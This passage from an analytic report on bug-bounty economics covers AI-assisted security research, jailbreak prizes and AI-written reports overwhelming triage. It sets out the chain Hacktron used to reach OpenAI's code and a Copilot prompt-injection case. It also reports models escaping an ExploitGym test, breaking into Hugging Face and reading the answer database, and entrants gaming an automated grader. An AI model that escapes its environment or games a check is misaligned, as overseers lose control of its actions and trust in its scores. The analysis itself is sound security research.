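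The researcher's formula may explain why higher payments had more effect on the reporting of difficult flaws. Suppose a search takes 100 hours at $100 an hour and has a 70% chance of success. The researcher could expect to lose about $4,800 at the old average payment and gain about $1,600 at the new one. But someone who comes across an easy flaw while using a product has already done most of the work and would probably report it for either payment.

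The difference matters to the developer because a higher reward applies to every flaw of that type, including those it would have heard about anyway. Suppose it receives 100 flaws a year at $1,000 each, and the elasticity is 0.2. Raising the reward by 10% brings in two more flaws and increases the bill from $100,000 to $112,200, so each additional flaw costs $6,100. By the same method, each additional flaw in Google's most sensitive products cost about $17,600, if the new rewards caused the whole increase. That is close to the average payment, and probably cheap for a flaw of that kind. On this evidence, OpenAI's decision to raise its reward for critical flaws to $30,000 makes more sense than an equal percentage increase at every level.

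The improvement at Google came from a small number of people. Researchers who already took part found more high-value flaws, and a few very productive newcomers joined. The total number of newcomers did not rise significantly, and the vast majority of them never found a real flaw.

Higher rewards can also attract bad reports, by the same arithmetic. If someone can generate an unchecked report for $5, sending it is worthwhile at a $6,500 reward when the chance of payment is above about one in 1,300. At $30,000, the chance only has to be above one in 6,000. The sender doesn't pay for the staff who check the reports that earn nothing. Wang and colleagues counted only confirmed flaws, so their study does not measure this effect.

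A developer can discourage such reports without cutting the reward by making each one take more work to produce. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) now requires a simple, reproducible test case for payment. This adds little work for a researcher who has already exploited the flaw but a lot for someone who has only a model's suggestion. A developer can also invite only selected researchers. Sridhar and Ng note that public programmes involve 3.5 times as many hunters as private ones but receive about ten times as many invalid reports.

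### How far the evidence applies to AI

These studies cover ordinary software and apply most directly to the websites, accounts and code around a model. Even there, the numbers may have changed. Wang and colleagues measured human effort in 2024 and expect AI tools to change the economics considerably. If researchers can respond to a higher reward by buying more tokens instead of finding more free evenings, raising rewards should increase the number of reports more than it did before. Researchers using these tools could also run out of easy flaws sooner.

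Labour is still the main cost in the bounties for universal jailbreaks, because Anthropic gives participants free access to the model. Payments in its first trial work out at about $20 an hour, but the figure could be between $13 and $29 because the hours are estimated. The public challenge of February 2025 paid less than $15 an hour on average, and nearly all participants received nothing.

A full prize can still attract an expert. The one universal jailbreak that participants found for Anthropic's exchange classifier took 100 hours, or $10,000 of labour at $100 an hour. To break even on a similar task, someone would need a 29% chance of winning Anthropic's $35,000 prize or a 20% chance of winning OpenAI's $50,000 prize. Most participants in the first trial could not reasonably have expected such odds. Many of them probably took part out of curiosity, for reputation or from an interest in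 safety, which would fit the low elasticity that Sridhar and Ng found.

Hacktron had another reason to search. It sells AI security tools, and the OpenAI case brought it international press coverage. The formula leaves out this benefit, which could easily have been worth more to the company than the $6,500.

### Selling a flaw elsewhere

Exploit brokers buy flaws and resell them, sometimes to customers who want to use them rather than fix them. Wang and colleagues say that brokers tend to offer "orders of magnitude" more than bounties pay, but for a much narrower selection of flaws. They give no prices for particular flaws. Taken literally, the phrase means at least a hundred times more, or $650,000 compared with Hacktron's $6,500.

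That comparison would mislead most people who find a flaw in an AI company's service. A misconfigured login exists at only one company, which can fix it within hours and make it worthless to a buyer. A broker would more likely want a flaw in software on millions of separate devices, where it may go unfixed for months. In the Hacktron case, the image-library flaw was probably easier to resell than the login flaw, but OpenAI's bounty covered only the login. Under such scope rules, a developer may pay a researcher nothing for the part of an attack that a broker would value most.

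Criminals may also buy flaws, depending on how easily they can make money from them. Sridhar and Ng report an argument by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, that stolen social media logins sell for little, so a company can outbid the black market with a bounty, whereas access to bank accounts is worth much more to a thief. By that reasoning, a way into a developer's private code could be worth far more than a way into one customer's chatbot account. Maillart and colleagues recommend paying researchers quickly and predictably to keep them from selling illegally, which a developer can do even if it cannot match the illegal price.

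There is no good evidence of a comparable resale market for jailbreaks, though some may be sold privately. The economic studies of bounties and their comparisons with brokers concern software flaws. The known prices for jailbreaks come from developers' prizes, competitions and Mozilla's 0DIN, which buys jailbreaks to report them to the affected company.

Jailbreaks could attract both sellers and buyers. Only the first finder could win OpenAI's full prize for GPT-5, so someone who found a different universal jailbreak a day later might have received nothing and been tempted to sell it. The confidentiality agreement was meant to prevent that. A buyer would also take a considerable risk, because the developer of a hosted model can update its classifiers without warning, people post other jailbreaks online for free, and a seller who demonstrates the prompt reveals it.

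## What small teams with commercial AI tools have found

Hacktron's report to OpenAI is probably the best-documented case of a small team using commercial AI tools to earn a bounty from an AI developer. Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of Hacktron describe how they did it in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), published under their online names, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob. Most of the details come from them, but OpenAI confirmed the flaw in its systems and paid for it.

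### From the forum to OpenAI's code

OpenAI's community forum runs on software from another company, Discourse, which also hosts it. People can sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. The researchers suspected that anyone who controlled the forum could use this arrangement to reach OpenAI's other services, so they first looked for a way into the forum.

In outline, the attack went as follows:

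1. The forum relied on an outdated copy of libheif, an open-source library that reads certain image files. A flaw in the library let the researchers run their own code on the forum's server and gave them an administrator's powers.
2. The server held sign-in tokens, which are pieces of data that prove a user has already logged in. Some of them also worked on ChatGPT, and a few belonged to OpenAI employees, according to Digital Trends' *Security researchers used Claude to hack into OpenAI*.
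3. An employee had connected Codex to GitHub, where OpenAI keeps its internal code. Control of the employee's account therefore gave the researchers access to the code.
4. The researchers used the employee's Codex to open a pull request, which is a proposed change that takes effect only if someone approves it. The change was harmless, and OpenAI never approved it.

Until OpenAI fixed its part, an attacker could have taken over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of anyone who signed in to the forum this way. What the attacker could then reach depended on which services each person had connected, such as email or Slack.

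The researchers began examining how the forum handled images on 23 July 2026. On 25 July, the timeline in rootxharsh and colleagues runs as follows:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:00–06:00 | The researchers gain control of the forum server |
| 08:00–10:00 | They report the problem to OpenAI through Bugcrowd |
| 13:30–15:30 | They enter employees' accounts, open the pull request, add this evidence to their report and stop testing |
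| 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its part |

The widely reported "less than 72 hours" is right, because the team finished within 69 hours even if it started at midnight in India on 23 July. But that excludes earlier preparation. The team had been researching AI companies for some time and already understood OpenAI's services well enough to guess that the forum was a promising place to start.

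The timeline also contradicts some press accounts. The researchers sent their first report before they opened the pull request, and went on testing for several hours afterwards. Tom's Hardware, however, relays their statement that they stopped testing as soon as they gained access and then reported the flaws. The extra testing made the report much stronger by showing that a weakness in a public forum led to OpenAI's private code, but it also took the researchers further into the company's systems.

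Accounts differ on how much the researchers saw in the code repository. Digital Trends says their access let them browse its files, while rootxharsh and colleagues say they chose a pull request because it would prove their access without exposing them to sensitive information. Both could be true if Digital Trends was describing what the access allowed rather than what the researchers did with it.

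OpenAI finished its repair about 14 hours after the first report, and at most about nine hours after the researchers began working in the employees' accounts. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* reports that the company told the Wall Street Journal it had narrowed the permissions on the forum's sign-in tokens and revoked the affected tokens. This is good evidence for the researchers' explanation of the second step, since narrowing the permissions would help only if they had been too broad.

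The researchers reported the forum flaw to Discourse on the same day, a Saturday. Discourse replied on Sunday, had a fix ready on Monday and published a security notice on Tuesday. It also isolated its image processing from the rest of the server, so a future flaw in an image library should do less damage.

OpenAI paid the $6,500 on 1 September, more than five weeks after the report. It said that its rules "explicitly excluded" testing of the forum and that the award was for the sign-in flaw on OpenAI's side. The award was the most OpenAI normally paid for a critical flaw at the time, so excluding the forum does not seem to have reduced it.

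### What the people did and what the model did

The researchers chose OpenAI as a target and thought of reaching it through the forum. They had examined Discourse before and knew that its own code was hard to attack, so they turned to the outside software it used. They also noticed that the forum handled one family of image files differently from the rest, which led them to libheif.

They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a copy of the Discourse software and asked it to inspect the installed library. The model found that some security fixes were missing. The library's developers had changed the faulty code the year before but had not labelled the change as a security fix, so Debian, the operating system underneath the forum, had not added it to its own copy. Tom's Hardware credits the people with finding the outdated library, but by the team's own account, the model did at least the decisive part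 of that work.

Finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. Opus 4.8 "struggled across several sessions" to write a working exploit, according to TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, and an agent using it produced a working exploit within a few hours. The agent worked on a copy of the forum software that the researchers ran themselves, so its failed attempts did not reach OpenAI's forum.

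The comparison is unusually closely matched because the same people gave both models the same flaw within a day or two. But it covers only one flaw, and the researchers may have learned something from the failures that helped them direct Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 had a 20% chance of success in each session, it would have failed four times in a row about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The episode suggests that Opus 5 was better at this task, but not by how much.

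The model wrote the exploit, but people used it against the forum and carried out the rest of the attack by hand, according to Tom's Hardware. They then had OpenAI's Codex open the pull request.

In *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, Trent (2026) objects to headlines that credit Claude with the breach. He argues that the library flaw gave the researchers access only to a forum server, and that OpenAI's sign-in flaw let them reach the company's code. He also points out that a fix for the library already existed, so ordinary maintenance could have stopped the attack.

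Trent is right about who was responsible, but his argument is less useful for judging what AI contributed. The researchers needed both flaws, because they could not have collected the tokens without taking over the forum. A skilled person could have written the exploit without Claude, but probably not within a day or so, and the researchers might have decided it was not worth the effort.

A better reason for caution about what the case implies for bounties is that OpenAI paid for the sign-in flaw, which the people seem to have found and used largely without the model. Claude contributed mainly to the attack on Discourse, and OpenAI paid nothing for that. The case is therefore strong evidence that a model can help researchers demonstrate a serious flaw, but weaker evidence that it can find the kind of flaw an AI developer will pay for.

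### The token bill and the kind of access

The researchers spent just under $3,000 on tokens over their whole two-month project, according to their own words quoted by TechRadar. Some reports give that sum as the token cost of the OpenAI attack. For example, Kanchwala (2026), in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*, mentions it alongside the OpenAI breach and no other target. The OpenAI part took an agent a few days, and its token cost is not public.

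The bill comes to less than $500 a month for each of the three researchers. A hobbyist might not want to spend that much, but it is a small amount for a company and far less than the researchers' time would have cost over two months.

The reports also differ on which version of Claude the team used. Digital Trends says the researchers had "regular Claude and Codex subscriptions", which matches one researcher's description of the team to Exame. But NDTV Profit says the Journal reported that they had a "special version" of Claude for "qualified cybersecurity practitioners". Tom's Hardware likewise says Anthropic had authorised them to use a version with fewer restrictions on security work.

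These reports are compatible if the researchers paid for ordinary subscriptions and Anthropic had also approved their accounts for security work. They probably had this approval, because two outlets specifically report it and a professional security company would have good reason to apply. Anthropic declined to comment to the Journal.

If the team had approved access, its success shows what vetted professionals can do with a commercial model, and Digital Trends goes too far in treating it as something anyone with a subscription could repeat. An attacker might find another way to get similar help, but this case is not evidence of that.

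### Other finds with published costs

The OpenAI breach grew into HEIF Heist, a project in which the researchers looked for the same image library in other companies' products. They say that the AI "started almost blind" and adapted the exploit to each company within one or two days. Most of the difficult work was already done by then, so a team with one good exploit for a widely used library can attack many more targets with little extra effort.

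Such a search can also disrupt the companies being tested. In this project, the researchers sent thousands of images, which repeatedly crashed the companies' image processors. As far as the researchers know, only Shopify noticed. A bounty hunter can avoid this problem by testing on a private copy of the software, but not every company's software is available to copy.

Hacktron had found a flaw in an OpenAI product before. OpenAI's Atlas browser gave web pages on the company's own domains access to powerful internal functions that browsers normally keep from websites. *hacking openai atlas browser* explains that a flaw on any of those pages would give an attacker the same access. The researchers recognised this danger, then used Hacktron's AI tool to search the code of several OpenAI sites for such a flaw. According to Hacktron, the flaw they found let attackers take over browser tabs, see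 which pages a user had visited and steal sign-in tokens.

Much as in the forum case, people worked out why one small flaw would have large consequences, and the AI tool helped with the laborious search for it. In both cases OpenAI had trusted one of its less important sites too much.

There are better cost figures for a search of oauth2-proxy, an open-source program that checks logins for other websites. Rahul Maini asked Claude Code to review the program repeatedly overnight, and later suggested a particular kind of configuration for it to examine. Hacktron's *Why Mythos Doesn’t Matter to Us* reports that the work uncovered two previously unknown flaws, cost about $200 in tokens and took one to two days of a professional's time. At $100 an hour, the labour would have cost $800 to $1,600, four to eight times as much as the tokens.

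An expert who suggests where to look can save more in token costs than they charge. Hacktron estimates that having a large model examine every file would cost thousands of dollars even on a program as small as this one, and tens of thousands on a larger one. Hacktron has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a system designed to search without an expert at lower cost.

In Hacktron's Chrome project, Claude Opus had an easier starting point than a bounty hunter usually does. The Hacktron researcher had already chosen the flaw and the target, a copy of Chrome nine major versions out of date. The exploit does not show that the model could have found a new flaw in the current version.

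| Project | Token cost | Human time | Outcome |
|---|---:|---|---|
| OpenAI forum and sign-in | Part of a total under $3,000 | A few hours | $6,500 from OpenAI |
| oauth2-proxy | About $200 | One to two days | Two new flaws |
| Outdated Chrome | $2,283 | About 20 hours | Working exploit for a chosen flaw |

The table's low figures for AI-assisted research do not all measure the same thing. "A few hours" for the OpenAI case probably leaves out the time the researchers had already spent studying the company. The table lists no bounty for the other two projects, so readers cannot tell whether the work would have paid for itself.

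Hacktron has also reported larger rewards. Google paid it $10,000 for a flaw in Antigravity, Google's AI code editor, that let a malicious website take over a user's computer. Hacktron says its work in a challenge run by the web company Vercel was worth $170,000. Hacktron employs experienced people as well as selling AI tools, so these rewards were not necessarily for flaws that AI found. There is also no clear evidence that Parameter used AI tools to find the $5,000 flaw it reported to OpenAI, so that case may not belong with the others.

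Hadrian, a security company in Amsterdam, examined open-source applications, including a dozen that the Dutch government uses. It found hundreds of issues within hours using widely available models, according to Techzine's *No Mythos, no problem*. Hadrian first mapped the parts of each program that an attacker could reach, then gave each part to an AI agent with instructions suited to that part. Separate agents reviewed the results.

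Hadrian has since released this method as a free tool that works with Claude Code, Codex and similar products. If it performs as described, how someone organises a search may matter as much as which model they use. However, "issues" is a loose measure, because it can include real faults that nobody can exploit. A bounty programme would pay nothing for those, so hundreds of issues might earn anywhere from a few rewards to hundreds.

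### Tests on known flaws

Published finds cannot show how often AI tools fail. Controlled tests can, because the testers choose the flaws beforehand and count every attempt.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is an early benchmark that scores AI agents in dollars. The researchers collected 40 flaws from 25 real software projects. Companies had paid a bounty of between $10 and $30,485 for each flaw. The researchers tested agents on finding a flaw without a description of it, exploiting a flaw that the researchers described, and repairing a flaw. An agent that found or repaired a flaw received credit for the original bounty.

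The best agent at finding flaws found five of 40 (12.5%), worth $3,720. The best success rates were 67.5% for exploiting a flaw that had been described to the agent and 90% for repairing one. The models of that time were therefore much better at exploiting or repairing a flaw they had been told about than at finding one.

The dollar scores add something that the percentages hide. The top score for repairs was $14,422, less than half of the largest single bounty. The agent that earned it must therefore have failed on the $30,485 flaw. Although it repaired 90% of the flaws, it received credit for at most 32% of their total value:

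14,422 / (14,422 + 30,485) ≈ 0.32

*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on harder material, mostly memory errors in C and C++ programs. The best agent produced a working proof of concept for 18% of the known flaws and repaired 34%. These results and BountyBench's are now mainly of historical interest because the models tested are more than a year old.

A test by the security company Xint suggests that results have changed quickly. For *The falling cost of a hack*, Xint had seven generally available models search for one critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Xint chose a flaw that was not in the models' training data, so they could not recall it. The best of the older models ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. A newer model found it for $43 in July 2026, and by September another could find it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

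The tenfold fall in two months concerns only one flaw, and models may improve at different rates on others. The testers also knew that the code contained a flaw, whereas a bounty hunter must also pay for searches of code that has no flaws or has flaws the model cannot detect. At $4.24 a search, a find would cost $2,120 on average if one search in 500 succeeded. The test is therefore better evidence that searches have become cheap than that finding a flaw costs $4.

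Newer tests also cover the step at which Opus 4.8 failed in the OpenAI case. ExploitGym has 898 problems based on real flaws, including some in V8 and Linux. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that an agent is given a known flaw and has to write working attack code for it. A high score would show that a model can do this part of a researcher's work, but not that it could have found the flaw.

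A test using ExploitGym also went wrong in July 2026, when OpenAI gave the problems to GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model, with their refusals of security work reduced. The models left their test environment, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and reached a database that held the solutions. A model's score does not reliably measure its ability to solve the problems if it can reach the answers. The break-in demonstrated skill against a real company, although no bounty hunter would have had permission for it.

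In one of its smaller comparisons, Hacktron asked two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 to write an exploit for Chrome, and only the most powerful, Sol Ultra, completed one. In another, it tested how well several models could find 15 repaired flaws in Fider, an open-source web application. The leading commercial models did best, but models that anyone can download were catching up quickly. The gap between commercial and downloadable models may therefore be larger for writing difficult exploits than for finding flaws in ordinary web applications.

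### Why a $55,000 flaw in a test is not $55,000 earned

Suppose Google once paid $55,000 for a flaw in V8, and a model reproduces the flaw in a test. The model's user could not have earned that sum, most obviously because Google has already paid the first person to report the flaw, and a second report would be a duplicate. Reporting the result as AI doing $55,000 worth of work for a few dollars would therefore be misleading.

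The test also removes much of the work that the reward paid for. The original researcher had to choose V8, decide which part of it to examine, and work through many ideas that led nowhere. A model given a description of the flaw does none of this. If a model could find only 5% of such flaws by itself and write an exploit for 60% of those it found, it would complete the whole job 3% of the time but score 60% on a test that supplied the flaw.

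The price of a flaw depends on how many people have the skill to find it. Google would have paid $55,000 because few people could find such a flaw. If many people had tools that could find it for $4, one of them would probably report it within days, or Google would find it first with the same tools. Past bounties are therefore a poor guide to what similar flaws will earn.

Benchmarks also include only flaws that somebody has already found. Some of the flaws left in well-tested software may have survived because they are harder to see, in which case a model's success rate on known flaws would overstate its ability to find new ones. The rate could instead understate that ability if models notice things that people tend to overlook, such as the unlabelled fix in the image library.

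Dollar scoring is still useful for comparing two models on the same flaws because, unlike a simple count, it gives more credit for more important flaws. A better way to estimate income would be to give researchers a fixed budget to search current products, then subtract all their costs, including those of unsuccessful searches, from the rewards that real programmes paid them.

### Selected successes and expert users

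People publish successful searches much more often than failures. Suppose 200 small teams search an AI developer's products, each with a 2% chance of finding something serious. There is about a 98% chance that at least one will succeed (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰), and its report will look as impressive as it would if success were common.

Hacktron has reported flaws in the products of many companies, which is harder to dismiss as luck than a single find. But its finds in HEIF Heist all come from the same library, so they are not independent. Hacktron, Hadrian and Xint also sell AI security products, so they benefit when readers conclude that AI has made attacks cheap. Their reports can still be true, and two of Hacktron's finds have better confirmation than most company claims receive, because OpenAI paid for one and Discourse fixed the other.

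The people in these cases were also experts. Hacktron's published work includes ways of taking over the desktop versions of Discord and Element, and the Element work dates from 2022, before ChatGPT. Researchers with that background could judge which of a model's suggestions were promising, and could recognise that an unimportant forum might lead to OpenAI's code. Because they already had serious hacking skills, the OpenAI case cannot support Digital Trends' conclusion that AI is giving such skills to people who never had to earn them.

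Hacktron similarly says that the most impressive results with large models depended on a skilled operator who knew what to look for, set up the work well and stepped in when the model went wrong. Its example is Mozilla, which found 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos, an Anthropic model then available only to selected partners. Hacktron guesses that Mozilla used at least $100,000 worth of tokens, or about $370 per vulnerability. Bobby Holley of Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs.

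Xint takes the opposite position, arguing that organisations should worry less about AI laboratories with large budgets than about an ordinary attacker with a commercial model and a credit card. Its V8 test supports part of this, since almost anyone can afford a $4 search. But someone still has to set up the search, recognise a real flaw among the model's answers and show that it matters. A test comparing beginners and experts using the same model would measure how much of this work the model can now do, which cannot be determined from cases in which experts succeed.

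The researchers, quoted by NDTV Profit, are more careful than many of the headlines. They write that AI is turning "more of this scarce expertise into compute", so that work which once took a well-funded team months can take days. That fits the evidence from the forum attack, where a model did in hours what might have taken a specialist much longer. Developers running bounty programmes will most likely see people who were already good at finding flaws find more of them and prove them faster.

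### Flaws in a model's behaviour

Nearly all these finds were flaws in software, even when the product was an AI system. Hacktron has reported flaws in Atlas, Antigravity, the AI browser Comet, the AI assistant Cluely and Microsoft's Copilot Chat for programmers. It describes only the Copilot flaw as a prompt injection. Text in a report about a software project could make Copilot's agent run commands if the project's maintainer opened the report with the agent. This happened partly because the model followed the text and partly because the product passed the text to the agent automatically. The second part is ordinary software that engineers can change.

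The evidence on jailbreaks is even thinner. The expert red-teamers who defeated Anthropic's two-stage classifier used automated tools, so automation can help find jailbreaks too. However, Cunningham and colleagues do not say that a small team did this cheaply with commercial products.

The success of AI tools against software may not carry over to model behaviour. The Hacktron agent could practise on a private copy of the forum software with no time limit, but nobody outside Anthropic has a copy of Claude and its classifiers. Every attempt therefore goes through a service that Anthropic can monitor, and the company can suspend the account responsible.

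The other reason is that an agent needs a way to check whether it has succeeded. With a software exploit, the agent can check whether its code ran on the server and try again if it didn't. A jailbreak is harder to check because it succeeds only if the answer is accurate and detailed enough to be dangerous, which in biology or chemistry may take an expert to judge. An agent that learned to exploit an automated grader, as some entrants did in Anthropic's first trial, could produce many convincing reports that described no real danger.

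Prompt injection falls between the two. Researchers cannot copy the model behind a hosted agent, but they can create test accounts and see whether the agent sent an email or opened a file that it should not have, so success is nearly as easy to check as it is for a software flaw. If small teams with AI tools begin to earn rewards for flaws in a model's behaviour, the first will probably be for prompt injection.

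## The growth in reports and the cost of checking them

AI tools have made it easy to report a flaw, whether or not the flaw exists, but checking the report still takes an expert's time. A programme can therefore struggle to check all its reports even while AI helps researchers find more real flaws.

Suppose a team can check 100 reports a month and receives 100, of which 15 are valid. With AI tools, researchers then submit 300 reports a month, of which 30 are valid. They have found twice as many flaws, but the team can still check only 100 reports. If it checks them in order of arrival, it will confirm about ten flaws, down from 15. The other 20 or so will wait in a queue with about 180 invalid reports, and attackers may find them in the meantime.

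### Why a false report takes so long to disprove

Many early AI-written reports described flaws that did not exist. The maintainers of curl, an open-source program for transferring data over the internet, received a lot of them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, shows one in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) whose faulty function, crash and debugger output were all invented. He told Computer Weekly (*Vulnerability reports*, 2026) that bad reports used to be easy to detect but had become long, detailed and plausible. When he asked questions, some reporters pasted them into an AI tool and sent back its answer. Each false report took volunteers between 30 minutes and three hours to check, according to Clubic's *L'IA menace le gagne-pain des chasseurs de failles* (2026).

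A report can also describe a product's behaviour accurately but wrongly call it a vulnerability. For example, Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* (2026) explains that some of the search company's products send requests to other servers by design. This behaviour is a vulnerability only if someone can bypass a control or trigger requests without permission. Staff need to know the product well to tell the difference.

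Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A typical report takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes to check, so the total was roughly 700 to 1,400 hours. A full-time employee works about 1,000 hours in half a year.

Stenberg quotes a more extreme example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would have cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. A bounty hunter who submitted such findings unchecked would leave the developer to pay for the review.

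### What happened at curl

curl began paying for reports in April 2019. Stenberg, in *curl bug-bounty stats*, later counted 477 reports, about six a month, of which 73 (15.4%) described real vulnerabilities. The average reward was $1,220.

The number of reports to curl's bug bounty doubled in 2025, and the proportion that were valid fell below 5%, according to Computer Weekly. Early in 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours, and none described a vulnerability. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting" by removing the incentive to send badly researched reports. Ending the bounty saved curl no money, because an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, had been paying the rewards and giving curl a share.

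The project moved its reports to GitHub, found the system unsuitable, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without restoring the rewards. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) states that by April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% were valid. Nearly all the reports showed signs of AI use, but invented flaws were no longer a problem.

The valid-report rate was about the same as before 2025, but the maintainers had more than four times as many reports to check. They refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August to rest. In October, Stenberg (2026) described in *Daniel's week* several days with about ten new reports each. At that rate, checking would take about 70 hours a week even at one hour per report, and Stenberg says that a report takes "hours to days".

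On 26 October curl began asking researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws. He wrote that the key maintainers were overloaded and that the project had to act "to survive".

Ten days later, Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. They came from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for finding flaws in open-source software, which curl had asked to join. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five (11%) and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last proposed a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

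The 11% is not directly comparable with the earlier 15%, because curl had raised the standard for calling something a low-severity vulnerability. The 11% also understates how useful the reports were, since 41 of the 45 identified something to fix. In September an Anthropic researcher had used the same scanner to find one of curl's most serious flaws in a long time, which the project would have missed if it had refused reports made with AI.

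### The cost of each valid flaw

A developer can estimate what it spends to learn of one real flaw:

cost per valid flaw = reward + (hours per report × hourly cost) / valid-report rate

If 15% of reports are valid, staff check about seven reports to find each valid one. If only 5% are valid, they check 20. Assuming each report takes an hour to check and an hour costs an illustrative $100, checking costs $667 per valid report at 15% and $2,000 at 5%. Adding curl's average reward of $1,220 brings the totals to $1,887 and $3,220.

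The table gives the checking cost alone, using the range of times that Clubic reports for false curl reports.

| Valid-report rate | 30 minutes per report | One hour | Three hours |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | $200 | $400 | $1,200 |
| 15% | $333 | $667 | $2,000 |
| 5% | $1,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 |

A programme spends 20 hours on checking for each valid report it finds if 5% of reports are valid and each report takes one hour to check. The figure is the same if 15% are valid and each takes three hours. A programme whose valid-report rate recovers may therefore save no time per valid report if each report takes longer to check. Stenberg says higher-quality reports do take longer.

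Duplicates have to count as invalid in this calculation, since the developer learns nothing new from them. If a quarter of valid reports are duplicates, a 15% valid rate falls to about 11%, and the checking cost per valid report, at one hour for each report received, rises from $667 to $889.

The formula also leaves out repairs. HackerOne (2026) reports that security teams resolve critical vulnerabilities 61% faster than two years ago, but that the backlog of valid, unresolved findings has grown by 131%. Better triage would not reduce that backlog, and might increase it by confirming real flaws sooner.

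### Volumes and valid reports on the platforms

Bounty platforms report rapid growth in 2026. Their figures call for some caution because the platforms sell triage and AI tools for handling reports and want customers to believe that bounties still work.

*Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) gives HackerOne's recent report volumes, and the company's chief executive, Kara Sprague, gave longer-term figures in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026). *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Felix Ng, 2026) includes numbers from HackenProof and Immunefi, which serve cryptocurrency projects. The Russian business newspaper Коммерсантъ covers the Standoff platform in *Баги от ума* (2026).

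| Platform | Reports received | Valid reports | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, third quarter of 2026 | Up 22% on the previous quarter and 130% on the year | Not given | Lee |
| HackerOne, since January 2025 | 2.8 times as many | 1.9 times as many | Help Net Security |
| HackenProof, third quarter of 2026 | About 6,100 a month, 2.4 times the December 2025 figure | Not given | Felix Ng |
| Immunefi, January to September 2026 | Up 136% on the year | Not given | Felix Ng |
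| Standoff, January to September 2026 | 18,400, which is 126% more than in all of 2025 | 4,700 accepted, up 48% on the year | Коммерсантъ |

Where platforms give both figures, the number of valid reports has risen but their share has fallen. On HackerOne's numbers, total reports had grown to 2.8 times their January 2025 level and valid reports to 1.9 times, so an additional report was about half as likely to be valid as an earlier one. If the time spent on each report stayed the same, the cost of checking per valid report would rise by 47%. Sprague says a growing share of reports is still awaiting a decision, so the true change may be smaller.

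Standoff accepted about 26% of its reports in the first nine months of 2026, down from at least 39% in the same months of 2025. The 2025 figure is a minimum because it divides the 3,200 reports accepted in those nine months by the roughly 8,100 received in the whole year.

In spring 2026, however, HackerOne (2026) said about 25% of findings were confirmed exploitable and that this rate had "held steady". The rate may have fallen afterwards, or the company may have used a different measure. Lee says the ratio of useful to useless reports is now improving, but doesn't publish the figures.

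Some of the additional valid reports describe serious flaws. The number of confirmed flaws of high or critical severity on Standoff rose by 68%, from 792 to 1,334, faster than the number of accepted reports as a whole. Stenberg has seen new findings at curl become less serious, but people had already examined curl's code unusually thoroughly.

Several platforms date the surge to February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and other more capable tools appeared. Lee's timeline labels January the "human-only submission era", which can't be right, since curl had been struggling with AI-written reports for much of 2025. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) describes a more gradual change. Submissions to the WordPress security company began to rise in October 2025 and had grown by 453% by spring. The share of reports whose researchers said they had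 used AI rose from 16% to about 66%.

### Countermeasures and their cost to newcomers

In the third quarter of 2026, HackerOne began requiring researchers to verify their identity before they submit to a bounty programme. This makes bans more effective, because a banned user cannot simply open another account. But honest researchers who work under pseudonyms must also identify themselves to the platform, and some may be unable or unwilling to supply documents. The number of reports still rose by 22% that quarter, though it might have risen faster without the checks.

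Other programmes limit who can submit, or how often. Node.js, which lets JavaScript programs run outside a browser, received more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, too many for its security team to handle. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains that the project then required submitters to have a minimum "Signal", a HackerOne score based on their earlier reports. Since 19 February, newcomers without a score have had to contact the team through a chat service instead.

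This could exclude many useful people. Stenberg says that most reports to a project like curl come from people who have never sent it anything before, although some of them will have a record elsewhere. A few productive newcomers also contributed to the improvement after Google raised its rewards in 2024. The Russian platform BugBounty.Ru instead limits how many reports new accounts can submit, which is fairer because it affects someone who sends 50 speculative reports much more than someone with one good finding.

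Automated triage reduces the hours people spend on each report. HackerOne says its AI agents now handle close to 50% of its report volume, closing clear duplicates, spam and reports that do not apply. HackenProof says AI triages 70% of its submissions without a person. Triage mistakes may most hurt newcomers whose correct reports look unusual, since established researchers are more likely to know someone to contact. HackerOne sends a closed report back to a person if the researcher comments on it.

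Elastic's system costs about $2 per report and leaves the final decision to a person. If 5% of reports were valid and the system cut an engineer's time on each from an hour to ten minutes, checking would cost about $370 per valid flaw instead of $2,000. On 764 old reports, the system's recommendations matched human decisions 85% of the time. But it rejects roughly 70% of reports after its first analysis, and if staff reject about the same share, a program that rejected every report would match their decisions 70% of the time. In a smaller sample of 300 reports, people had accepted only 68% of those the system would have accepted.

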